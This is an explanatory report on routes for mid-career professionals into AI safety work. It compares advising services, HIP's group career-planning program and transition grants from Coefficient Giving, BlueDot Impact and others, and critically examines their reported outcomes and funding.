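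The detour is easiest to justify for someone who lacks one specific skill and can learn it quickly on the job. It would be a poor choice for someone with 15 years of auditing experience, who already has the aptitude and mainly needs to learn about AI.

### Successif's funding and current work

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants totaling $778,570 for Successif's career advice. It then recommended another $1,149,000 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024), bringing the total for advising to about $1.93 million.

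Successif still advises individuals, but it now also works with organizations and with people already in the field. Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025) records a further $227,000 for RAISEimpact, where consultants help the leaders of AI safety organizations improve their management and culture. Successif also runs a free 17-week fellowship for professionals in AI safety and policy. Participants learn to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy, complete a final project and write an op-ed, according to *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*.

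Course providers and advisers also work together. BlueDot Impact planned its one-hour online session, *Inside Successif*, with Successif. The schedule included 20 minutes on common problems in changing careers and 20 minutes in small groups with advisers, split between technical work and policy.

### Arkose and the researchers who had not applied

Successif waits for people to apply. A senior machine learning researcher who has never thought much about AI safety will not apply for help entering the field, however useful they might be to it. Arkose, a small nonprofit, contacted such people first, aiming to get experienced machine learning professionals involved in technical safety research sooner.

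Arkose looked for researchers with work accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, and emailed those most likely to benefit from a call to offer them one. This outreach produced 179 calls. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 professionals. If each of the 179 was a first call with a different person, email brought in more than half of these professionals. That is a good result for unsolicited email to busy people, though the number of emails sent would make it more informative.

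Arkose announced that 78 percent of the professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. A footnote adds that this is 78 percent of those who gave feedback immediately after the call, and only 52 percent did. The calculation goes as follows:

- 52 percent of 311 is about 162 people who answered.
- 78 percent of 162 is about 126 people who said the call had accelerated their involvement.
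- 126 out of 311 is about 41 percent.

The other 149 people did not respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of them would have agreed, to about 88 percent, if all of them would have. It is probably below the 78 percent found among respondents, because people who enjoy a call are more likely to fill in a form about it.

Even at 41 percent, the result is encouraging. More than 120 experienced professionals, many of whom had not sought advice, told Arkose that a conversation had helped them make progress. At a minimum, the calls were pleasant and seemed useful to many busy people.

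Arkose's survey cannot show what people did after their advising calls. They answered within minutes of hanging up, before their involvement could have changed much, so "accelerated" was closer to a prediction or a statement of intent. It might have meant reading a paper for one person and changing research topics for another. Some were probably being polite to an adviser who had just given them free help. To find out more, Arkose would have had to ask again after six months or a year and check what people had published or where they worked. A reader of its closing announcement asked whether it had tracked career changes or research in this way.

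People who apply for advice are already moving toward the field, and many would enter it without advice. Researchers who answer an unexpected outreach email were less likely to be heading there anyway, so any later career change is more likely to be due to the call, although some may already have been interested in safety.

Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. Over the previous year, it had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones, but they gave it little feedback and often none. With only enough money to continue for a short time, it decided to close rather than radically change its work to suit funders whose objections it did not know.

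When a reader asked why funders had turned down a program with such positive feedback, Arkose suggested that funders might have worried that clumsy outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. It stressed that this was a guess and that several factors were probably involved. The worry is reasonable, since a prominent researcher who comes to dislike the field may influence students and colleagues. Arkose's survey could not have settled whether the worry was justified, because it went only to people who had taken the call, and anyone put off by the email would not have done so.

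Funders may also have wanted evidence of cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a later funding round that awarded about $13 million to 28 organizations helping people into high-impact careers across many causes. The funder aimed to focus on mid-career and senior professionals, and its most common grants went to advising and fellowship programs linked to effective altruism, so it was open to both advising and an experienced audience. But it judged those programs by how many career moves they could bring about for the money, which can't be calculated from Arkose's 78 percent. It also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

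### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours advises far more people than Successif or Arkose, but usually only once. Applicants fill in a form that takes about ten minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice*, those who are accepted prepare some further information and then have one video call, and the adviser sometimes stays in touch. During the call, the adviser reviews the person's options, suggests next steps and can introduce them to experts and hiring managers.

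80,000 Hours asks its advisers to hold 10 to 12 conversations a week, according to *Open position*, its job advertisement from May 2026. In a single call, the adviser has to judge where the person has an advantage over others, whether they have a realistic picture of the problem, and which introduction or objection is most likely to change what they do next. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that advisees often know their own field better than the adviser does, and it expects new advisers to learn two or three subjects well enough within a year to challenge senior people who work on them.

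Demand has grown much faster than the number of calls. The first, second and fourth columns of figures below come from the 80,000 Hours review of 2023 to mid-2025, and the third is the second divided by the first.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
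| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

An applicant in 2024 was less than half as likely to get a call as an applicant in 2020, though this comparison is approximate because some calls follow applications from the year before. Ratings barely changed as the service grew and became more selective. The quality of the advice may have held steady, or people may tend to rate a friendly hour of free help about six out of seven regardless of the advice.

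In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence. It raised its bar for advising, which cut calls by about 20 percent, and set a higher bar for applicants mainly interested in something other than AI. Its advisers also began approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, as Arkose had done. By May 2026, their conversations were largely about AI safety, with a smaller share on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

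80,000 Hours does not break down its published call figures by experience, so it is unclear how many experienced professionals it serves. Its typical advisee used to be fairly early in their career and unsure what to do, but it now tries to attract older people. 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI* invites readers to discuss how to make the most of their experience, and mentions founders, policymakers and AI researchers among the more than 8,000 people the organization has spoken with. One of its advisers previously spent two years advising hundreds of management consultants who wanted more impactful work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. The 2026 job advertisement lists reaching more senior audiences among the experiments the team wants to try, which suggests that it does not yet reach as many senior people as it would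 like.

80,000 Hours reports that 95 percent of advisees would recommend the service and that 76 percent changed their career plans to something higher-impact. A change of plan is more concrete than a feeling of acceleration, but it is still self-reported, and an established professional who changes plans may not find a job that fits the new one, even after a year of searching.

80,000 Hours' advising service remains small for an organization with such a large audience. It had four advisers at the end of 2025 and aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. It has also released a test version of AdvisorBot, an AI tool that helps people prepare for a call, look through jobs and get career advice without waiting for an adviser. For an experienced professional, the human services differ mainly in how long they last. One call with 80,000 Hours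 may be enough for someone who needs an introduction or a second opinion on two job offers. Someone who expects a long search would do better with Successif, where the same adviser can follow their applications and rejections over several months.

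## Group career-planning programs

Advisers have time for only a limited number of calls. In a group career-planning program, people who want to change careers give each other much of the help an adviser would. Each participant plans their own move, and the group meets on a schedule to discuss the plans and check whether people are acting on them.

A planning program has a small group, a weekly call and a facilitator, like a course on AI safety, but the group spends its time on the participants' own careers. Everyone on a course studies the same subject, and a participant can finish with a good grasp of interpretability and no idea where to apply for jobs. A planning group also differs from advising, because the other members may know no more about AI safety employers than the person asking. They bring experience from other professions and are facing a similar decision.

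People can also plan alone. 80,000 Hours' *8-step career planning course* guides them through a workbook by email, one step a week, to produce a written plan, but nobody will notice if they stop partway. High Impact Professionals (HIP), an effective altruism organization, finds that experienced people often feel isolated in their goals, lack time and structure, and struggle to stay motivated, which a group can help with in ways a workbook can't.

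### The six weeks

High Impact Professionals (HIP) has run its Impact Accelerator Program since 2023. The program is free and online, and it is for mid-career and senior professionals who do not already work at an organization HIP considers high-impact. The next round runs from October 26 to December 6, 2026, and HIP plans no other until 2027. HIP says participants spend two to three hours a week working alone and 90 minutes a week in a group session. That comes to 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks, about as long as BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course.

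For the first round, High Impact Professionals (2023) tentatively planned two weeks on the ideas of effective altruism, two on the kinds of work open to professionals, and two on participants' obstacles. Participants now explore their options, write a plan, and start to carry it out. They begin discussing obstacles in the second week.

In week one, participants start the workbook, which combines reading on how to compare options with practical tasks. High Impact Professionals (HIP) doesn't ask anyone to quit their job at this stage. At the first group session, the facilitator gives a short introduction, then participants talk in pairs in breakout rooms. HIP wants them to take an interest in each other's progress early on. It also circulates a slide deck with everyone's goals and a short biography, so people can find useful contacts outside their own group.

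From week two, the group holds what HIP calls mastermind sessions. One person takes the "hot seat" and describes their biggest obstacle or uncertainty, with the relevant background. The others then suggest ideas and actions. A lawyer might say she can't decide whether to apply for policy jobs now or publish something first, and a former civil servant in the group might know someone who hires for those jobs. Everyone can take a turn, but only five weekly sessions follow the first, so a group of more than five has to fit two people into some of them.

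HIP also messages participants each week to encourage them to book a one-to-one call with someone new in the program. Participants can talk to facilitators too, and HIP may add sessions on subjects such as networking or job searches.

By the end of week six, participants should know what they want to do next and have taken the first steps, though few will have a new job. Each group meets twice more, and its members can then join monthly alumni sessions, according to *Impact Accelerator Program*, a funding appeal by High Impact Professionals. The organization follows up with participants after one month, two months and six months, then every six months.

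### Volunteering and the giving pledge

HIP wants participants to act during the program. Participants can't control how quickly an employer hires them, but they can volunteer or donate much sooner.

HIP keeps a document that organizations can use to find skilled volunteers among its participants. For someone moving into AI safety, a small volunteer project has the same advantages as the projects Successif recommends.

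High Impact Professionals (HIP) also encourages participants to take a pledge with Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organization that promotes donations to charities it considers effective. The main pledge is a lifetime commitment to give 10 percent of one's income, and people can take a trial pledge first. HIP attributes only about a tenth of its impact to new pledges. It values the pledges mainly because giving is within people's control, whereas most career changes come months after the program.

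In September 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported that over 20 percent of participants took a new pledge. Between May and August 2026, its published total of participants rose from 359 to 569, but the number who had taken a pledge during a round rose only from 78 to 80. Either the two newest rounds produced almost no pledges or HIP revised its count.

### Why HIP vets applicants

High Impact Professionals (HIP) gives applicants a test task, which its staff assess without seeing the applicants' names. HIP selects carefully because it believes the main risk of admitting weaker applicants is that the strongest participants would leave, rather than the weaker ones. It bases this belief on feedback after the first week, when participants most often comment on the high caliber of the other people.

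The theory suits this kind of program because the other members provide much of the advice. A head of operations with 20 years of experience is unlikely to give up her evenings for suggestions from people who have never managed anyone. On a course, she could still learn from the reading even if she found the other participants dull.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) has not reported a test of the theory, however. *Claudifying program operations at HIP*, an August 2026 post on automating its administration, gives a dropout rate of 1.5 percent for 2025, or about three people if HIP reached the 200 participants it expected that year. Such a low rate fits the theory, but it could also mean that busy people enjoy the program. HIP could learn more by running a few groups with a lower bar for admission.

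Vetting is also the step that currently limits how many people the program can help, according to High Impact Professionals, which is hiring a recruitment manager to run it. Rounds have grown from about 30 participants in 2024 to over 100 now.

### Running the program with 1.6 staff

HIP was able to run all its programs in 2024 and 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff because volunteers led almost all the groups. To add a group, it needed another facilitator but not another paid adviser.

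Each round still takes a lot of administrative work. High Impact Professionals (HIP) lists about 350 tasks, including outreach, vetting and sorting people into groups, which used to take two days. HIP now uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for some of the routine work. By August 2026 it had mostly automated 11 percent of the tasks, but a person still reviews and sends every message.

A drawback of relying on volunteers is that someone who leads discussions well may know little about who is hiring in AI safety, whereas Successif's staff study that job market as part of their work. HIP has five staff and plans to have around 14 within two years, but the new posts it has advertised are in management, operations, recruitment and launching programs, not advising.

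In 2025 HIP also launched the Career Impact Track, a self-guided version of the program. Participants get the workbook and weekly reminders, and HIP matches them with others for accountability. The track does not need a facilitator for every group, so HIP can take many more people. HIP also has less reason to vet them, because a weak participant can waste less of other people's time. But participants lose the mastermind sessions, where several experienced people question a plan and suggest ways around an obstacle.

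High Impact Professionals (HIP) ran the pilot alongside a regular round. By September 2025, the pilot had led to 11 giving pledges and no confirmed career changes, according to HIP. It was too early to expect many career changes, so these results are weak evidence about whether the format works.

HIP has since put a version of the workbook online for free, and says its next new program could be self-guided and open to anyone. Professionals curious about the method can already try the exercises, preferably with a friend who is also thinking of changing careers.

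### From workplace fundraising to careers

Devon Fritz and Federico Speziali founded High Impact Professionals (HIP) in 2021 through Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Charity Entrepreneurship and its network of donors provided $100,000 in seed funding. HIP was for people who expected to do most of their good outside their day jobs, such as a banker who donates part of her salary or a lawyer who offers charities free services. The founders cited an estimate that effective altruism organizations were rejecting between 47 and 124 people for each role, and hoped that other ways to contribute would ease the frustration this caused.

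High Impact Professionals' (HIP) first project helped employees raise money for charity at work. HIP's *Fundraising Campaigns at Your Organization* (2022) reports that eight campaigns in 2021 raised about $240,000, an average of $30,000 each. One unusually large campaign raised most of the money, and without it the average falls to $4,000.

High Impact Professionals began to focus on careers in 2023, after testing several approaches and concluding that moving skilled people into high-impact jobs offered the greatest benefit (High Impact Professionals, 2024). It launched the Impact Accelerator Program and a directory where employers can look for candidates. About 20 people took part in the program's first round.

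With this change, HIP began preparing people to compete for the scarce jobs to which it had once offered an alternative. Tony Gao, commenting on its funding appeal, asked whether the program was subsidizing something already in oversupply. Nina Friedrich, HIP's executive director, replied that organizations still struggle to find exceptional senior candidates. She added that participants don't all need existing jobs, because some start organizations, join boards or advise others.

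HIP's funding has been less steady than its growth suggests. According to EA Forum's *High Impact Professionals (organization)*, HIP received $320,000 in May 2022 from the Future Fund, which was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and individual donors have also supported it. In November 2024, HIP had enough money to last until February 2025 and was asking for at least $136,000 to run for another year, which is less than the largest grant BlueDot Impact offers a single person for leaving a job (High Impact Professionals, 2024). According to HIP's summary of 2025, a later grant from Coefficient Giving extended its funding by two years.

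### A program for all causes

HIP runs the program for several causes, not only AI safety. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* lists the causes HIP serves as global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Someone who joins because they are worried about AI may end up managing operations for a malaria charity, or may keep their old job and donate. Given its aims, HIP can reasonably count both outcomes as successes, but neither adds anyone to the AI safety workforce.

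It is hard to tell how often participants move into AI safety. High Impact Professionals (HIP) gives only totals for all causes in its calls for applications and its public summary of 2025. Its *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024) mentions "roles in AI Safety" among the results but gives no number. The August 2026 call lists four organizations that participants have joined: GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship, Malaria Consortium and MATS, the only one that specializes in AI safety. These are examples, so they don't show what share of career changes are into the field.

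The lack of a breakdown matters to donors who care mainly about AI. In a comment on HIP's funding appeal, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda called HIP's results extremely impressive but was unsure how far he would agree with its definition of "high-impact". He asked Friedrich to clarify the definition, and she offered to discuss it with him.

HIP's most detailed AI example is a participant who had left AI safety for three years to focus on meditation and joined the program with little sense of direction. They regained their motivation and found a contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy, where they worked on forecasting AI risks and planning for different scenarios. They credited HIP with helping them clarify their goals and restart their job search. They later co-founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible wellbeing and moral status of AI systems. The case suggests that the program can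 help someone return to the field, but it is weaker evidence about people who have never worked in AI safety.

Some participants probably move in the other direction, such as a person who arrives intending to work on global health but chooses AI after comparing causes during the program. If enough people do this, a program for all causes could bring more people into AI safety than one that admits only those who have already chosen it. HIP could check this by recording each participant's preferred cause at the start and comparing it with the work they do later.

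HIP could also put people interested in AI safety in the same group, similar to what it has already done for founders. *Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track* (Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean, 2026) introduced a track for people thinking of starting a nonprofit or a company, including companies whose founders plan to give money away. HIP created it after noticing that many participants had become founders without special material or groups. The August 2026 call offers no equivalent for AI safety, so a participant's group may include nobody else who wants to work in the field.

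HIP asks for applicants who are "EA-aligned" (broadly in agreement with effective altruism), but encourages people who don't meet its criteria to apply anyway. A security engineer who worries about AI but has no interest in comparing charities might find some of the program irrelevant, and could learn more about the field from a course or a specialist adviser. The program better suits someone who is still choosing between causes, or who knows what they want to do but keeps putting it off.

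## Grants that pay for a career change

Courses, advising and planning groups are free, but they don't cover living expenses. A person who leaves a job to spend six months preparing for a different one needs savings, a partner's income or a funder. A transition grant pays a person to spend a set period moving into a new field. People in AI safety usually call the ones that pay mainly for study or practice "upskilling grants".

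Scholarships, project grants and fellowships can look similar to career-change grants. A scholarship pays for a degree. In 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers' tuition, fees, living expenses and travel, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*. A project grant pays for a piece of work or a new organization, so the funder mostly judges the project. In a fellowship, an organization chooses a group of people and runs a program for them. Open Philanthropy recommended $318,000 for a pilot fellowship in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Consultants for Impact — Career Transition Fellowship*. The money went to the organization running the pilot, a nonprofit that helps management consultants do more good with their careers.

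Someone living on a transition grant has no employer to withhold tax or provide health insurance, so they have to budget for both. Under BlueDot Impact's grant agreement, recipients are not its employees or contractors, and BlueDot advises them to consult a tax adviser.

Funders sometimes mix these categories. Coefficient Giving pays for degrees out of its transition program, and BlueDot calls its transition grant a "fellowship grant".

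### MIRI's retraining project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then focused on technical alignment research, ran an early program of this kind. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* lists an award of $150,000 in June 2018. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant to fund stipends, structure and guidance for programmers and other technically skilled people considering a move into AI safety. MIRI expected each person to need three to six months, and believed stipends would make it easier for people who already shared its concerns to leave their jobs.

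By September 2018, MIRI had made two grants without taking formal applications (MIRI, 2018). Buck Shlegeris, a former PayPal engineer who had recently joined its research staff, chose the candidates. In a later comment, he said that the number had risen to three and that he had met all the recipients while recruiting for MIRI. He wanted people who were already mostly sure about safety work, rather than people who liked machine learning and might consider safety work if it proved interesting. A skeptic willing to spend a few months on the arguments might also have fit.

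Two of the three had finished by then. Both had replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One got a job in AI safety, and the other took a data science job and hoped to move into safety later.

Two people are too few to give a success rate. Shlegeris had found them through a hiring process, so they were probably stronger candidates than most people who would answer an open call. Even so, one of them did not get into the field right away.

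### Coefficient Giving's program

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, launched its program in 2020 as early-career funding, mainly to pay for graduate study. It later renamed the program and explicitly opened it to people further along in their careers, but expected graduate study to remain a large share of the grants. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a total of $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. It doesn't break this down by career stage, so the amount that went to experienced professionals is unknown.

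Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers independent study, unpaid internships, professional certificates, online courses, postdocs and periods of career exploration as well as degrees. It is open to people in any country who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, particularly those from AI and biology. Coefficient Giving gives examples of people it would consider, and several are well into a career:

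- a former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study and look into career options in AI safety
- a software engineer who wants three months to earn certificates for a career in information security
- an experienced management consultant who wants three months to explore ways to use their skills and apply for jobs
- a professor in a technical field who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore AI safety or governance.

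Of the four, only the engineer moving into information security has a plan that centers on a qualification. The others mostly need time to learn about the field and find out where they would be useful, and the consultant could spend part of the grant applying for jobs. The professor takes the least risk, since a sabbatical normally ends with a return to the same post.

Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought deeply about catastrophic risks and have skills that could make a substantial difference. Applicants must explain how the proposed activity would help them enter a particular career, and how that career would reduce the risks. The plan can be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, as long as the applicant has examined it critically.

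Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a rough budget, a resume, and transcripts if they have them. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy still allowed 500 words for each. The shorter form saves time, but it leaves someone with 15 years of experience little room to explain how that experience applies to AI safety, so much of the explanation has to go in the resume. Some applicants also have a brief video interview. Coefficient Giving takes applications all year and tries to decide within six weeks.

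Recipients must tell Coefficient Giving about any other income during the grant period, including paid work and other grants, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length. This affects experienced people more than students, because a lawyer or consultant can easily pick up paid work on the side. Applicants who plan to take on such work should mention it in the budget from the start.

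In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks but make the final decisions itself. BlueDot had started its own transition grants that spring. During that period, anyone who applied to both funders could not count on two fully independent evaluations.

### BlueDot's transition grants

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and are for people ready to work full-time on a move into AI safety or biosecurity. In March 2026, when the program was still in development, BlueDot's *The Bridge* described it as selective grants for exceptional people with a strong track record who would leave their current careers. A month later, BlueDot was accepting one- to two-page proposals from people in its own network, such as course participants and facilitators. It has since opened the program to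 people with no previous connection to BlueDot.

According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, the organization has awarded $5.3 million in 84 transition grants, an average of about $63,000. That is already about 70 percent of the total Good Ventures lists for Coefficient Giving's program from 2022 to 2025. BlueDot's total includes biosecurity grants, so the amount for AI safety is somewhat smaller.

BlueDot expects grant recipients to commit full-time and does not allow them to hold another job, even part-time. This rules out a lawyer who wants to keep a few clients or an engineer whose employer would agree to a three-day week. BlueDot may fear that recipients with jobs will keep postponing the career change. But a part-time job would also reduce the size of the grant and give the recipient work to go back to.

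Every week, recipients report what they have produced, what evidence they have gathered, how their thinking has changed and what they need to decide. They also have longer conversations with a contact at BlueDot about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. BlueDot makes introductions where it can, and recipients write a short report when the grant ends. This is closer supervision than many senior professionals are used to, but it could help someone working alone for the first time in years, because the check-ins should expose a bad plan within weeks.

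A recipient who takes a full-time job must return the remaining money. Someone who received $60,000 for six months, spent it evenly and started a job after four months would return about $20,000. The returned money lets BlueDot fund someone else, and the rule rarely gives recipients a reason to delay starting work, because a salary is usually worth more than what is left of the grant. The exception is a senior person offered a junior job that pays less than the grant.

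BlueDot looks for applicants who have recently done work such as research, writing, organizing or technical projects. The application form takes about 45 minutes. For promising applications, BlueDot may read a work sample, contact a reference or ask an expert. It interviews selected applicants and decides in about two weeks.

Applicants who have no work in AI safety can submit strong work from another field. A security engineer might submit research on software vulnerabilities, and a civil servant might submit a regulation they helped write. But BlueDot Impact still wants signs that the applicant is already moving toward AI safety. People with demanding jobs and small children have the most trouble producing those signs, and they may need the grant most. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia.

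### Rapid Grants

A person who isn't ready to resign can apply for a smaller grant. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000 for time, living costs, computing, travel, events or other resources. Applicants spend about 15 minutes on the form and get a decision in about five days. BlueDot pays a lump sum, and recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

These grants used to be much smaller. At first, BlueDot Impact expected to pay only people on its courses, and only to reimburse expenses of £50 to £1,000. It would not normally pay for their time. According to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, most of the first 77 grants paid for computing and access to AI models. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and later $20,000. It has now awarded $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, an average of about $3,200.

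An average grant would replace a week or two of a senior engineer's salary, so few recipients can be using these grants to leave a job. An experienced professional could better use one to take two weeks of unpaid leave and try a small research project before deciding whether to apply for a six-month transition grant. The result would also be evidence of recent action. BlueDot says it is more likely to give Rapid Grants to people already in its community or active in AI safety or biosecurity, which puts complete newcomers at a disadvantage.

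### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

For years, the main alternative to Coefficient Giving for individuals seeking grants was the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations and gave them out mostly in small grants. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totaling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. It paid for research, videos, community groups and other projects as well as upskilling.

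A software engineer named Jay published the details of one upskilling grant. He had 3.5 years of industry experience, and his only background in machine learning was half of an online course. He gave the fund three amounts, equal to 50, 75 and 100 percent of his earnings as a contractor, and it paid him 75 percent for six months, plus tutoring and computing costs. The fund told applicants to spend one or two hours on the form, but Jay agonized for days over how much to ask for. He published his full request so that others would not have to do the same.

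The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers explained that few others made AI safety grants when it started, but several funders now have large programs, including some for career transitions. The managers also thought they could do more good with their time elsewhere. Some of the grants this manager was keenest on, including grants to individuals, had been legally complicated for the charity that housed the fund.

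The managers plan to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share applications. Individuals can apply there. Giving What We Can expects this last allocation in late 2026, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

The rest of the money will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds has set up with a new full-time team and about $1 million. Individuals can apply, and grants will typically be below $150,000. But EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people, including upskilling grants. It thinks the field is short of new organizations that could use a large increase in donations. An engineer who wants six months to study will therefore probably have a weaker case there than one who wants to start a testing company.

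### Who needs the money, and who can study for a degree

Coefficient Giving and BlueDot differ most in how much the applicant has to need the grant. Coefficient Giving favors people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or who can get it only with serious restrictions. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. BlueDot asks what the grant would change, such as how soon the person starts, how ambitious the plan is or how good the work will be. It doesn't require that the move be impossible without its money.

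Coefficient Giving's rule makes each grant more likely to fund a career change that would not otherwise have happened. BlueDot risks paying people who would have switched anyway, especially since it looks for people who have already started to. But a strict test of need could exclude someone who would eventually switch without a grant but could do so a year earlier with one. It also rewards applicants who describe their finances as bleakly as possible.

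Their other main disagreement is over degrees. Coefficient Giving pays for master's degrees, PhDs, law school and degrees in public policy. BlueDot Impact generally does not, because it thinks a master's or PhD is not the most direct route for most people.

BlueDot is probably right for most experienced professionals, since a two-year degree started in fall 2027 would delay their move until 2029. A degree makes more sense when an employer requires one, or when a person needs more new technical knowledge than they could learn in a few months. One-year master's degrees, which are common in the UK, shorten the delay.

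| | Coefficient Giving, transition funding | BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No published range | $20,000 to $200,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Awarded | $7.5 million, 2022 to 2025 | $5.3 million, 84 grants | $4.3 million, 1,359 grants |
| Usual time to decide | Within six weeks | About two weeks | About five days |
| Other paid work | Recipients must report it | Not allowed | No published rule |
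| Degrees | Yes | Generally no | No published rule |
| Need | Applicant lacks sufficient funding, or can get it only with serious restrictions | Grant must meaningfully improve the move | Money must have a clear role |

### What became of the recipients

Coefficient Giving publishes the career histories of four of its grant recipients. One of them, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft and used her grant for a summer of study and a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, where she co-authored a widely used test of whether people can trick language models into giving harmful answers. She now works at the UK AI Security Institute.

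Bryce Cai had co-founded a biology software company. He received a grant for three to six months and planned to work through introductory projects in technical AI safety, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship. He dropped the plan and built a set of tests to measure how well AI agents can use protein-design tools. SecureBio hired him full-time. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

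Robi Rahman, who moved from chemical engineering, received a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while completing a master's degree in data science. He later worked at Epoch AI from 2023 to 2025 and is now on MIRI's technical governance team. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, spent a year reading and doing research at two institutes, then received a second grant for a PhD at Cambridge on law and AI.

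All four now do relevant work, but a funder choosing examples for its own program will naturally choose people who did well. The number of people who shared the $7.5 million is not public. If the average grant were $50,000, about 150 people would have received one, and four good outcomes would be compatible with almost any success rate.

The histories also provide little evidence about senior people. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention a long career before the grant for any of the four, and two used grants for degrees. None of them resembles the senior engineer, the management consultant or the professor in its list of possible applicants.

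Jay's record is more useful because he included the failures. After five months on his upskilling grant, he won a place at MATS, but by his own account he got little done there. His sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, describes how he turned to interpretability, accepted six more months of funding for it, and then realized that it didn't suit him. He ended up doing engineering tasks for a collaborator who was better at the research. A funder checking on him after nine months would probably have recorded a failure. But more than a year after the first grant, the UK government's AI task force hired him to work on evaluations, where his old software engineering skills were useful.

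The only publicly available systematic review of such grants is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers 23 grants from two of the fund's early rounds. Sempere looked up the recipients at least two years after they got the money. He spent little time on each and relied mainly on Google and two online forums. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

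| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent. He found this disappointing at first, but noted that a fund that makes risky bets should expect many failures. His own table shows a slightly higher rate, with 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent, and 41 percent of the money) meeting or exceeding expectations. If the six recipients he had little information about had all succeeded too, the rate would be 74 percent. That is plausible, because when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

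These figures don't measure how often career changes succeeded, because Sempere compared each grant with what he thought one could have expected of it, and the grants also funded projects such as videos about AI and a community center in Moscow. He also relayed readers' warning that the fund had changed a lot by 2021.

He found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better. This supports BlueDot's preference for applicants who have already started. But it raises a problem for transition grants in general, because they are meant to help people do something they have not done before. Experienced applicants can partly avoid the problem by choosing work close to their old profession, as Jay eventually did.

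BlueDot could soon produce better evidence. It collects a report from each recipient at the end of the grant and may ask for another later. If it published how many of all 84 recipients, including those who had stopped replying, held AI safety jobs a year after their grants ended, applicants could use that figure to plan.

### One engineer's six months

The argument for a transition grant is easier to judge with a particular person in mind. Suppose that a software engineer with 12 years of experience earns $180,000 a year and has a partner who works part-time and one child. She wants to build tests of what AI systems can do. Her budget for six months, with invented but plausible figures, is as follows:

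| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Living costs and tax, at $7,500 a month | $45,000 |
| Health insurance, at $1,500 a month | $9,000 |
| Computing and access to AI models | $4,000 |
| Travel to two conferences | $3,000 |
| Tutoring | $2,000 |
| Total | $63,000 |

The total equals BlueDot's average transition grant and is 70 percent of what she would have earned in those six months. A funder who pays it assumes that working full-time will speed up her move, that she would not pay for the time herself, that the work she produces will persuade an employer to hire her, and that a suitable job will exist when she finishes.

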